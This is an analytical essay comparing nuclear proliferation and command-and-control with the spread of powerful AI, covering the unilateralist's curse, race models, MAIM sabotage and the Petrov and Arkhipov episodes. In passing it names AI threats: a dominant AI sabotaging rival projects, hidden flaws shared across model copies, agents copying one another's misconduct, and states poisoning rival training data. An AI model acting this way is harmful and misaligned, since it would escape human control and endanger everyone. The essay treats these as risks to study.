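During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then fired the tenth over the Pacific as scheduled. Nobody in charge had thought about how this might look to Soviet intelligence. Later that month, American air defence headquarters received a false report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, after a radar operator loaded a tape that simulated an attack.

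Extra safety measures can create new dangers. American commanders worried that they could not tell a broken radar link from the start of a Soviet attack, so they kept a bomber armed with thermonuclear weapons circling over their early-warning station at Thule in Greenland. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed near the base. There was no nuclear explosion, but one would have looked like proof of an attack. Sagan reasons that if a rich country with a professional military under civilian control made such mistakes, poorer states with weaker civilian control will probably make more.

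Events since then have given some support to each side. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon, and fights between nuclear states have stayed limited. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* counts only two cases before its publication in which the forces of two nuclear states fought each other: the Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969 and the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999.

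But the limits on conflict between nuclear states are loosening. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Narang and Sagan (2022) accept that nuclear weapons make their owners more cautious. They also point out that in 2019 India became the first nuclear state to bomb the undisputed territory of another, and they think luck has done more than skill to keep such crises from escalating. In May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days.

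Waltz was less accurate about preventive attacks. He thought states would be reluctant to bomb a rival's nuclear programme because the rival could start again. Israel nevertheless bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear programme, with the United States joining nine days later. Waltz may still have been right that such attacks achieve little, since Iraq continued its programme in secret and Iran's enriched uranium remains unaccounted for.

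Statistics have not settled the matter. Earlier research suggested that pairs of nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller used different methods and found no significant reduction. They also found evidence that nuclear weapons embolden a state against opponents that have none, but Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, found that this result relies heavily on how Bell and Miller set up their analysis. There have been few pairs of nuclear states and very few wars between them, and the estimated effect on war changes too much with the method to be reliable.

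Caitlin Talmadge, in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, concludes that having more nuclear states may be "somewhat better, until it is much worse", which seems the fairest verdict. She argues that more nuclear states strengthen deterrence by giving an attacker more retaliation to fear, but the gain is small because deterrence was already strong. Meanwhile, states with several rivals have more ways to misread one another and end up in a war that none of them wants.

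### The arithmetic of independent holders

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate a completely unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz has to be right every time. A short formula shows how unfair. Suppose there are *N* holders, each has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and they act independently. All of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one causes it is

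1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, nine holders produce a risk of about 0.9 per cent a year and a hundred holders about 9.5 per cent. For a hundred holders to produce the same risk as nine, each would need a *p* of about 0.009 per cent, about one-eleventh of the original figure.

Nobody knows *p* for nuclear states, and the long peace does not narrow it down much. The nine states have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 520 years, counting India from its 1974 test. If *p* were 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting through those years without a nuclear attack would be about 60 per cent. If *p* were almost 0.6 per cent, the chance would still be 5 per cent. Nine holders would then produce a combined risk of about 5 per cent a year, so the record is compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from almost nothing to that level.

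AI can have many more holders. At a *p* of 0.1 per cent, 10,000 holders would make a catastrophe within the year practically certain. Probably at least that many organisations could run a strong open-weight model today, and none has caused a catastrophe. So *p* must be far below 0.1 per cent for holders of today's published models, presumably because these models can't yet do enough harm by themselves. If a future published model can, the number of holders will become a serious concern.

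Real holders differ from the identical, independent ones in the formula, and these differences do not all change the result in the same direction. One difference is that some holders are far more dangerous than others. If ninety-nine holders had a *p* of 0.01 per cent and one had a *p* of 5 per cent, the total risk would be about 5.9 per cent a year. Stopping the one dangerous holder would cut it to about 1 per cent, while stopping all the others would leave it at 5 per cent. In that case, a government should worry much more about who the holders are than about how many there are.

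Deterrence can also lower *p* as *N* rises, which is Waltz's argument put in terms of the formula. For this effect to outweigh the growth in the number of holders, *p* has to fall at least as fast as *N* rises. That might have happened when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, but it seems unlikely that the hundredth holder of an AI model makes the other ninety-nine more careful.

Defence lowers the chance that a holder's attempt to cause a catastrophe succeeds. If each of a hundred holders had a 0.1 per cent chance of making an attempt, defenders would have to stop about 91 per cent of attempts to bring the risk back to that of nine undefended holders. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defenders could do this against the worst attacks. Browsers such as Chrome get frequent updates, but the software that runs power grids and water plants may go unpatched for years, sometimes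 because the company that wrote it no longer exists. A new virus can spread before anyone has a vaccine.

Finally, holders may fail together. If a hundred companies run copies of one AI model with a hidden flaw, the same event could trigger it in all of them. In the extreme case, where they always fail together, the chance of any failure in a year is 0.1 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if they fail independently. But any failure then hits all hundred at once, and nobody with an unaffected system is left to respond. The average number of companies that fail each year is the same either way. Nuclear states have less of this problem because each built its own arsenal and procedures, whereas one popular open-weight model can have thousands of users. Different models could also fail together if AI agents copy one another's misconduct.

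### When the most optimistic actor decides

The formula treats a catastrophe as a kind of accident. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that having more actors is dangerous even when all of them are sane, careful and trying to do good. The unilateralist's curse arises when each member of a group can alone take a step that affects everyone. Each member judges whether the step would do more good than harm, and some judge wrongly. The step happens if even one member favours it, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

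Their main historical example is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. Then staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the design together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was bad for democracy and kept the Cold War going.

In the mathematical version, the step has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each actor sees *V* plus a random error and goes ahead if the total is positive. Suppose that *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then goes ahead by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. If every actor is equally careful, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four actors and more than 92 per cent with fifteen.

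Publishing a model's weights fits this pattern closely. Fifteen companies might have similar models, and fourteen might decide that theirs are unsafe to release. If the fifteenth disagrees and publishes, everyone gets the model and nobody can take it back. The mathematics assumes that the actors care only about the common good, but companies also have commercial reasons to publish, which would make the release of an unsafe model more likely. On the other hand, companies that read the same research and run the same safety tests will tend to make the same errors, so each additional company adds less risk than it would if it judged independently.

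Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor should become more cautious as the group grows. Before acting, it should ask what it would believe if all the others had considered the same action and decided against it. In one version of their model, a lone actor should act whenever it estimates the action's value to be above zero. With two actors, the threshold for each rises to 0.54, and with four, to 1. This requires no treaty or communication, but each actor has to know roughly how many others there are and be willing to distrust its own judgement.

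The curse also works in reverse when every actor has to agree. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution, so the member most pessimistic about it decides whether it can pass. An international limit on AI training would have the same weakness if every country with enough chips had to consent. As the number of holders grows, a reckless release becomes more likely, and so does a failure to agree on preventing one.

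*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects to the gloomy name and notes that people tend to invoke the idea when they want to stop somebody else from acting. The mathematics gives this objection some support, because when a step is beneficial, a large group very likely includes somebody who sees that and takes it, even if the rest are too timid. Having many independent holders therefore makes it less likely that something useful is wrongly withheld. Whether that benefit is worth the danger depends on how bad the worst mistakes are, and they are very bad for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

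### Racing with more rivals

Holders who are still competing to build a technology face a further problem, because precautions take time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

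After that, only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the cut brings a gain of *εse*/*µ*. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, which counts only if the team would have won anyway, and that happens one time in *n*. The cost is therefore *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, which gives

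*s* = *µ* ÷ (*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. More teams make it worse because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less reason to worry about what happens if it does.

The table shows the chance of disaster for *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. When *µ* is 2, the gap between the most and least capable teams possible is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

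| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 15 | 87% | 88% | 88% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when every team knows where it stands. The leader then takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead, so it can be safe if it is far ahead but takes almost no precautions if a rival is just behind. AI companies mostly know where they stand, since outsiders publish their test scores, and the top two are often nearly level.

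More teams make disaster less likely in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *µ* at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 1.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

In the simplest case, *s* depends only on the product of enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*), so halving the enmity does as much good as halving the number of teams. For five teams with *µ* at 2, halving the enmity would cut the chance of disaster from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. Governments can't easily merge five AI companies, let alone American and Chinese ones, but they might be able to make each side less afraid of the other's success.

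The percentages mean little, because nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real companies. The model also assumes that the race ends when one team wins, after which the winner has everything and the losers' precautions no longer matter. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, and a company that causes a small disaster can lose customers or face regulators before it causes a large one. The nuclear arms race didn't end with the first bomb either. The Soviet Union tested its own four years after the United States, and the rivalry continued. The model is most relevant if an AI system could permanently end the competition.

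### Does deterrence carry over to AI?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that governments will not let anyone build an AI powerful enough to dominate all other states. If one state tried, its rivals would be in danger whether it lost control of the AI or kept control and could use it against them, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project. If every state knows this, none should expect such a project to succeed, and so none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes the position of the leading powers.

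A state could carry out the sabotage in stages. Its spies would first read a rival developer's messages. Next, hackers or bribed employees could secretly damage training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power supply, and then bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues see no good way for the developer to protect itself. Burying a giant data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars, and not keep out spies or hackers.

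MAIM is closer to Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor than to mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls. For Waltz, deterrence meant threatening punishment so severe that a rival would never attack. Under MAIM, states mainly threaten to disable a rival's project before it is finished. Waltz's doubts about preventive strikes therefore apply to MAIM. The victim can start again more secretly, and the attacker has to be willing to strike repeatedly.

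A more basic difficulty is deciding when to strike. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has said which training run counts as a bid for domination. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI grows in value gradually. If each new model is only a little better than the last, a rival never reaches an obvious moment to act, and a state that waits for one may act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds, watching rival projects and keeping verification up to date among the "wicked problems", which have no clean technical solution.

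Watching a rival is hard because satellites can show that a data centre is running, but they can't detect a better training method, and the most important progress may be of that kind. A state could therefore miss a dangerous project, or attack a harmless one and perhaps start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections to prevent such mistakes, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. Inspections would help, but in the race model, knowing a rival's position also encourages the leader to cut corners when the race is close. Inspectors should therefore reveal what a project is for without revealing how far ahead it is.

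Sabotage also has uncertain effects. A Chinese government that wanted to stop American AI would have to disable several companies, many of which could restore their work from copies. Hendrycks and colleagues favor cyberattacks that the victim may mistake for ordinary bugs, but a state that never learns of the sabotage cannot be deterred by it. If the saboteur reveals its methods to make the threat believable, the victim can fix the weaknesses.

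MAIM could still make a government hesitate before trying to seize a decisive lead in secret, because its rivals might find out and attack. It is a weaker restraint than nuclear deterrence, though, because so much depends on what each side thinks it can detect and destroy.

The threat of sabotage behind MAIM hardly works against individuals and non-state groups, because somebody who has downloaded an open-weight model has no large data centre to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM, like nuclear deterrence, works only if dangerous capabilities stay with rational actors, and they rely on controlling chips and weights to keep those capabilities from terrorists. Threatening to punish attackers does not solve the problem either, because AI may make it harder to trace a cyberattack to the people behind it, and some attackers would not mind being caught.

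### One holder, a few or many

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a single holder extremely dangerous, even though having only one would avoid races and reckless releases. They compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Such a nation might learn to find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that works, and so escape nuclear retaliation. At home, AI surveillance could keep a dictatorship in power permanently. A monopoly would also tempt whoever controlled the AI to seize power.

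The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, the one historical example of a monopoly on a decisive weapon. Waltz thinks that nuclear threats worked better in those years, and that President Truman's may have helped get Soviet troops out of Azerbaijan, in northern Iran, in 1946. But the United States did not use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union or even to prevent the first Soviet test. This is only mildly comforting, because a powerful enough AI, unlike the bomb, might improve itself and sabotage every competing project.

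The attempt to gain a monopoly could be as dangerous as the monopoly itself, because rivals that expected a monopoly would be tempted to act before it was established. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

Having several holders protects the world against domination, but each new holder adds less protection. A second strong AI power greatly limits the first one's freedom of action, and a third adds some protection in case the other two make a deal. The thousandth adds almost nothing, because a company running last year's model on a few dozen rented chips could not stop a government with the best model and a million chips. But while *p* is small, each new holder adds about the same risk of misuse, so the thousandth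 adds about as much as the tenth.

This points towards a few holders at the frontier and tight limits on who can obtain the most dangerous abilities. A small group can negotiate, monitor one another and agree not to publish a particular model, though its members would still face the dangers of the race and could threaten each other with sabotage. Having many holders can keep a useful technology available when the leading powers would rather withhold it, and if the holders use different models, a flaw in one will not disable them all. These advantages matter for most uses of AI, but they would not make up for a thousand private groups being able to start a pandemic.

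Keeping the number of holders small also leaves everyone else dependent on how those few choose to behave. Under the NPT, most of the world has to trust five nuclear powers, and many governments feel that those powers have not kept their commitments. Countries without frontier AI would have even more reason to object to a similar arrangement, since they would be giving up more than a weapon. They would depend on a few foreign companies for a technology that they need in their schools, hospitals and armies.

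## Who can order a nuclear strike, and what stops an unstable leader?

In most of the nine nuclear states, one person can probably order a nuclear strike, and in several, including the United States, nobody else has to agree. Other people have to carry out the order, and some of them could question it, stall or refuse. They would be most likely to do so if the order came unexpectedly in peacetime. They would have less time and weaker grounds for refusing in a war or serious crisis, when a leader is most likely to consider using nuclear weapons.

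### The always/never dilemma

A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when the right person orders their use, even just after a surprise attack. It also wants them never to work without that order, whether through an accident, a theft or a rogue officer. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. For example, requiring a code from the capital stops a rogue missile crew from firing, but it also stops a loyal crew from firing after an enemy has destroyed the capital.

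*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) uses the dilemma to compare nuclear command and control in all nine nuclear-armed states. Command and control means the people, procedures and machines that warn of an attack, support the decision and carry launch orders. Each state strikes a slightly different balance, and several have changed theirs.

The US president was originally given control of nuclear weapons out of fear of unwanted use. President Truman had little to do with the order that sent atomic bombs to Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, drafted the order, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The order listed four possible target cities and directed the air force to drop more bombs as soon as they were ready. After Nagasaki, Truman took the decision away from the generals,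 and for some years he left the bombs with a civilian agency. Presidential control looked like a safety measure because, through the 1960s, presidents were often more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than their military advisers.

The need for speed then made it hard to involve anybody else. In the late 1940s American bombers needed 40 to 45 days to prepare for war. By 1957 they needed two hours, and soon afterwards both superpowers had missiles that could reach the other in about half an hour. That is enough time for one person to make a decision by telephone but not for Congress to hold a debate.

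A leader who alone can order a strike may also be dead or out of reach when the order is needed. President Eisenhower prepared for this by pre-delegating authority, which means giving subordinates permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. In 1956 he let air defence forces use them against bombers attacking the United States. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they had no time or no means to contact him.

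Pre-delegation, which gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, helped ensure the weapons would work when needed, but it carried alarming risks. In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Other standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even a conventional one. At a meeting in October 1968, all the advisers present urged President Johnson to change those orders, and he did. The last known formal pre-delegation ended in 1992, after better radars and communications had made it less necessary by making the president easier to reach in time.

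American sole authority is therefore partly a product of efforts to restrain generals. The designers worried much less about who would restrain the president.

### Who decides in each country

The table follows Lewis and Tertrais, with later changes for China, Pakistan and North Korea. A question mark means outside experts disagree or are partly guessing. "None known" may mean only that a government has kept its arrangements secret.

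| State | Who decides | Must anyone else agree? | Pre-delegation | If the leader is killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | No | None known since the 1990s | Vice president, then the Speaker of the House and others in a fixed order |
| Russia | President | The defence minister or chief of the General Staff may have to confirm (?) | Only through Perimetr, a last-resort system that officers can use if leaders have switched it on, nuclear weapons have exploded in Russia and all contact with the leadership is lost | Prime minister; unclear after that |
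| Britain | Prime minister | Probably not, though two officials authenticate the order (?) | Sealed letters tell submarine captains what to do if Britain is destroyed | Up to three secret deputies whom the prime minister chooses |
| France | President | The head of the president's military staff may have to enter a code (?) | None known | President of the Senate under the constitution; emergency arrangements are secret |
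| China | Central Military Commission, in practice probably Xi Jinping | Probably not (?) | None known | No known procedure |
| Israel | Prime minister | Probably the defence minister or another minister (?) | None known | An acting prime minister |
| India | Prime minister, as head of a Political Council | The national security adviser may have to authenticate the order (?) | None known | An alternate command authority, with few public details |
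| Pakistan | A committee of civilians and officers, chaired by the prime minister | Yes, by consensus or, failing that, a majority | A 2010 law allows it; its use is unknown | Foreign minister, then other civilians, with a military officer only seventh in line |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | No | A 2022 law orders an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system | No known successor arrangement |

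Lewis and Tertrais see two broad patterns. The presidents of the United States, France and Russia hold executive power personally and tend to decide alone. The prime ministers of Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel govern through cabinets, and people in those countries expect a nuclear decision to be more collective, even where the prime minister has the last word.

These collective checks may be weaker than they look. China's Central Military Commission had seven members in 2019 but, after purges of its generals, only two by the end of January 2026, including Xi. According to Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, a Chinese strike is believed to need approval from the heads of two separate committees, but Xi heads both. Israel's prime minister has often been defence minister too, in which case another minister reportedly takes the second role. In Pakistan, the generals probably have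 the most influence on the committee, whatever the voting rules. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 further strengthened the army chief and put an army officer in charge of a new strategic command.

Even for Britain, experts disagree about what checks exist on a nuclear order. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), defence officials who think an order is wrongful can lawfully appeal to the monarch, and Parliament could remove the prime minister through a vote of no confidence. But members of Parliament would first have to learn of the order. Lewis and Tertrais report that the prime minister alone can authorise a strike, and that former officials vigorously deny that the head of the armed forces must agree.

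A law North Korea adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear weapons. The law orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", on a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system. Whether officers or machines would carry out the strike is unclear. Kim presumably hopes to deter attempts to kill him. But the law strongly favours ensuring retaliation over preventing a mistaken launch, so a false report of an attack on the leadership could start a nuclear war.

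### How an American order would reach the weapons

No leader can physically launch a missile alone. Top leaders have the authority to order a strike, but they depend on crews far down the chain of command to carry it out, and those crews mostly have to act in pairs. In principle, this gives several people a chance to stop a bad order.

Feaver distinguishes between the military waking the president because an attack seems to be on the way and the president waking the military to ask for a strike. The American system is built for the first situation. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once, and radars can pick up the missile about ten minutes later. Teams in Nebraska and Colorado judge how likely it is that the attack is real. An officer at this stage can prevent a disaster by reporting low confidence in the warning, and needs no special legal ground to do so because assessing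 the warning is part of the job.

If the warning looks serious, officers set up a conference call and add more senior people until they reach the president, who would probably have less than ten minutes to decide. Advisers can argue against a strike, and the president may listen. But according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the president does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress and can decide without consulting anybody.

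William Perry, a former US defence secretary, says that a nuclear order can go directly from the president to the commanders, and that the defence secretary has no power to stop it. Officials have given conflicting accounts, however, and many people believe the secretary has to confirm the order. Ordinary military orders do go through the secretary.

A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase known as the "football", which contains a book of prepared strike options. Lawyers have already checked these options against the law of armed conflict. If the president wants a different strike, planners can design one, but lawyers and officials at several offices would review it first. Their review could delay a new plan, but not one already in the book.

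The president then calls a command centre, usually the one in the Pentagon, and proves his or her identity with a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code confirms only who is giving the order, not whether the order is sensible or lawful.

The senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, are in the best position to refuse a launch order because they would know whether an attack was under way. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told the Federation of American Scientists that an officer who received an unexplained order should ask for more information and bring in other senior people. In peacetime, nothing would force these officers to hurry.

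They could also refuse outright, and would be legally required to if the order were unlawful. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be militarily necessary, must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not harm civilians out of proportion to its military purpose. But an officer who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful can go to prison for up to five years in peacetime, and can face the death penalty in war.

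Once the command centre accepts the order, it can send the crews a coded message of about 150 characters within a minute. The crews compare its codes with those on cards in their safes. On a submarine, four people take part in the launch, and they would be ready to fire about 15 minutes after the order arrived.

Land-based missiles can launch in as little as two minutes, and nobody can recall them. Five crews of two officers control each group of 50 missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them, even if the other six officers refuse.

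The crews have the same legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, but they would have almost no information to judge it by. An officer in an underground bunker can't tell whether the president is responding to an attack or has lost his mind. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to join a missile launch crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from training and later discharged him. Submarine crews may have a little more room to hesitate. Lewis and Tertrais cite a captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order arrived in peacetime.

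The law gives limited protection against an unstable president, because whether a strike is legal depends on the circumstances. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans. He thinks it would be proportionate if the president could show that it would have that effect. A president could make such an argument much more easily in a war than in peacetime. Weaver is not very worried about a president who suddenly goes crazy, but says there is not much protection against one who is "erratic in a war".

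It is also unclear who would win a dispute over whether a strike was legal. At a Senate hearing in 2017, a senator asked Kehler what would happen if the president ignored advice that a strike was illegal. Kehler replied that this would be a "very interesting constitutional situation" (Singh 2018, *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*). The president can dismiss an officer who obstructs the order, though finding a willing replacement would take time.

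### Nixon in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Twice, senior American officials have worried enough about a president to try to add a check of their own.

In November 1973 Richard Nixon told a group of congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later. By the following summer he was drinking heavily and facing impeachment. James Schlesinger, his defence secretary, reportedly told military officials to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on any nuclear order from the president. The evidence for this is press reports and later recollections, and no written order has come to light. Nixon resigned without giving a nuclear order, so it is unknown whether the officers would have checked first.

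After supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack. He also told the officers who would handle a nuclear order to make sure he was involved. Milley later defended both actions before Congress.

Milley's instruction was closer to the existing rules than Schlesinger's. According to the Congressional Research Service, the chairman is not in the chain of command for a launch but would join the conference that authenticates the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". Schlesinger reportedly wanted officers to seek approval from somebody else, which no rule required. The officers would not have had to obey either instruction, and a call might not have given anyone the power to stop a strike.

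Both episodes are somewhat reassuring about the people around a president, but less so about the system, because officials had to improvise. They also raise an awkward question about who should decide that an elected leader is unfit. If one general can quietly put himself between the president and the weapons, another could do the same for worse reasons.

### How often leaders are ill

Few presidencies have collapsed as publicly as Nixon's, but leaders often fall ill in office. In 2025 Nick Wilson, George Thomson and Matt Boyd published a study that used biographical information on 51 dead leaders of the nine nuclear states. According to the University of Otago, where Wilson works, eight died in office of chronic disease, five of them from heart attacks or strokes. Another 15 had confirmed or possible health problems that probably hastened their departure from office. Together, the two groups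 make up 45 per cent of the leaders studied.

Wilson thinks illness probably impaired the performance of all 15. In Israel, Menachem Begin was so depressed that he spent his last year as prime minister isolated at home, and Ariel Sharon fell into a coma after a stroke. François Mitterrand hid his advanced prostate cancer and remained president of France until 1995, although his doctor had concluded months earlier that he could no longer do the job.

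American presidents have concealed illness as well. Eisenhower's doctor described the president's 1955 heart attack as a digestive upset. Kennedy's aides lied about his Addison's disease, a serious disorder of the adrenal glands. This secrecy is a problem for any safeguard that relies on subordinates, because they can hardly allow for an illness they don't know about.

The study shows that poor health is common among such leaders, but it can't show how much their poor health raises the danger of nuclear war. It has no comparison group of healthy leaders, and the researchers had to judge impairment from biographies, often decades later. Leaders who have died also tend to come from earlier generations, which had worse medical care. Some of the links between leaders' health and particular events are speculative. For example, Wilson suggests that Nikita Khrushchev's poor mental health probably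 contributed to the Cuban missile crisis, but Khrushchev also had strategic reasons for putting missiles in Cuba.

It is hard to predict a leader's decisions from a diagnosis, and healthy leaders can make terrible decisions too. Wilson believes that illness, steroids and amphetamines probably harmed Kennedy's performance in 1961 and 1962. Yet Kennedy also made good decisions in those years, such as resisting advisers who wanted to bomb Cuba during the missile crisis.

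Wellerstein therefore dislikes the usual picture of a "crazy president" who suddenly orders a strike. He points out that mental illness is often subtle and methodical. A leader in decline might give an order that sounded reasonable to tired and frightened people in a crisis. Wellerstein also worries about leaders who are not ill but have poor judgement and aggressive advisers. A safeguard that works only against obvious insanity would miss most of these cases.

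*Trump's health* (Wilson, 2026), a letter to the medical journal BMJ, responded to a debate about Donald Trump's mental state by drawing attention to "broader systemic failures". Wilson suggests medical and psychological assessments before and during a leader's time in office, term limits, and ways for voters to recall politicians. Medical checks might catch dementia or the effects of a stroke. They seem less promising for recklessness, which is not a disease, and a leader who could choose the doctors could probably pass the checks anyway.

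### Does it help to seem mad?

Some leaders have wanted their enemies to think they were unstable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when doing so would be suicidal, but it becomes more believable if the leader making it seems unstable enough to carry it out. H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, recalled that Nixon called this the "madman theory" and hoped it would frighten North Vietnam into making peace.

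Nixon tried something like this in October 1969, when he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert so that the Soviet Union would notice, become alarmed and press North Vietnam for concessions. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri found in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) that the alert did not produce the concessions he wanted. It also created a risk of accidents, because bombers flew with nuclear weapons on board and commanders did not know the purpose of the exercise.

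Later research gives the theory only limited support. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), Roseanne McManus used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness and compared how those leaders fared in disputes. She found that such a reputation generally made it harder to deter challenges. In a crisis it sometimes hurt too, although a slight reputation for madness could help under certain conditions. In earlier work, McManus argued that seeming fanatical about one issue is more useful than seeming irrational about everything. An opponent can satisfy a fanatic by giving way on that issue, but has little reason to make concessions to someone who might attack anyway.

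Joshua Schwartz is more favourable to the theory. In *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), he reports five survey experiments in which a leader who seemed mad gained some advantage over foreign opponents but lost support at home, which could cancel the advantage. These experiments can't settle how a real opponent would respond, because survey respondents are not heads of government under threat of attack.

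The tactic also makes it harder to judge whether a leader is really unstable. If a president often makes wild threats for effect, advisers may ignore a real warning sign, and a foreign government may mistake a bluff for preparations to attack.

### What subordinates did in 1962 and 1983

There is no well-documented case of a crew refusing a genuine order to launch a nuclear weapon. The best-known stories about subordinates who prevented a nuclear war are about Soviet officers who had received no such order.

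On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was hot, short of air and out of contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said many years later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

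Popular accounts describe a formal vote of three officers in which only Arkhipov said no. Historians disagree about whether any rule required such a vote, and other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky came close to firing. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov described a dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns nearby. He thought Savitsky could easily have mistaken this for an attack. Arkhipov may well have had a calming influence, but the evidence does not establish that he single-handedly saved the world.

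The second case occurred on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow. The satellite system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and unreliable, and that ground radars had not confirmed the attack. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

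Petrov could not have launched a missile. His job was to assess the warning and pass it up to people who would assess it again. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the Soviet leadership would have launched on the satellite report alone, and Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no such decision could rest on a single source. But the alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were terrible. If Petrov had reported that the attack was real, he would have put frightened, elderly leaders under great pressure. He probably removed a serious risk, though nobody can say how large it was.

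Petrov's judgement was a safeguard because he could stop bad information from reaching his superiors, but the officers on B-59 were a danger as well as a safeguard. Khrushchev had not ordered them to fire the torpedo, but they may have been physically able to fire it without him. Governments later added locks and codes to weapons to prevent unauthorised use. These measures make it harder for a modern crew to start a war alone, but they also leave the crew with less information with which to question an order from above.

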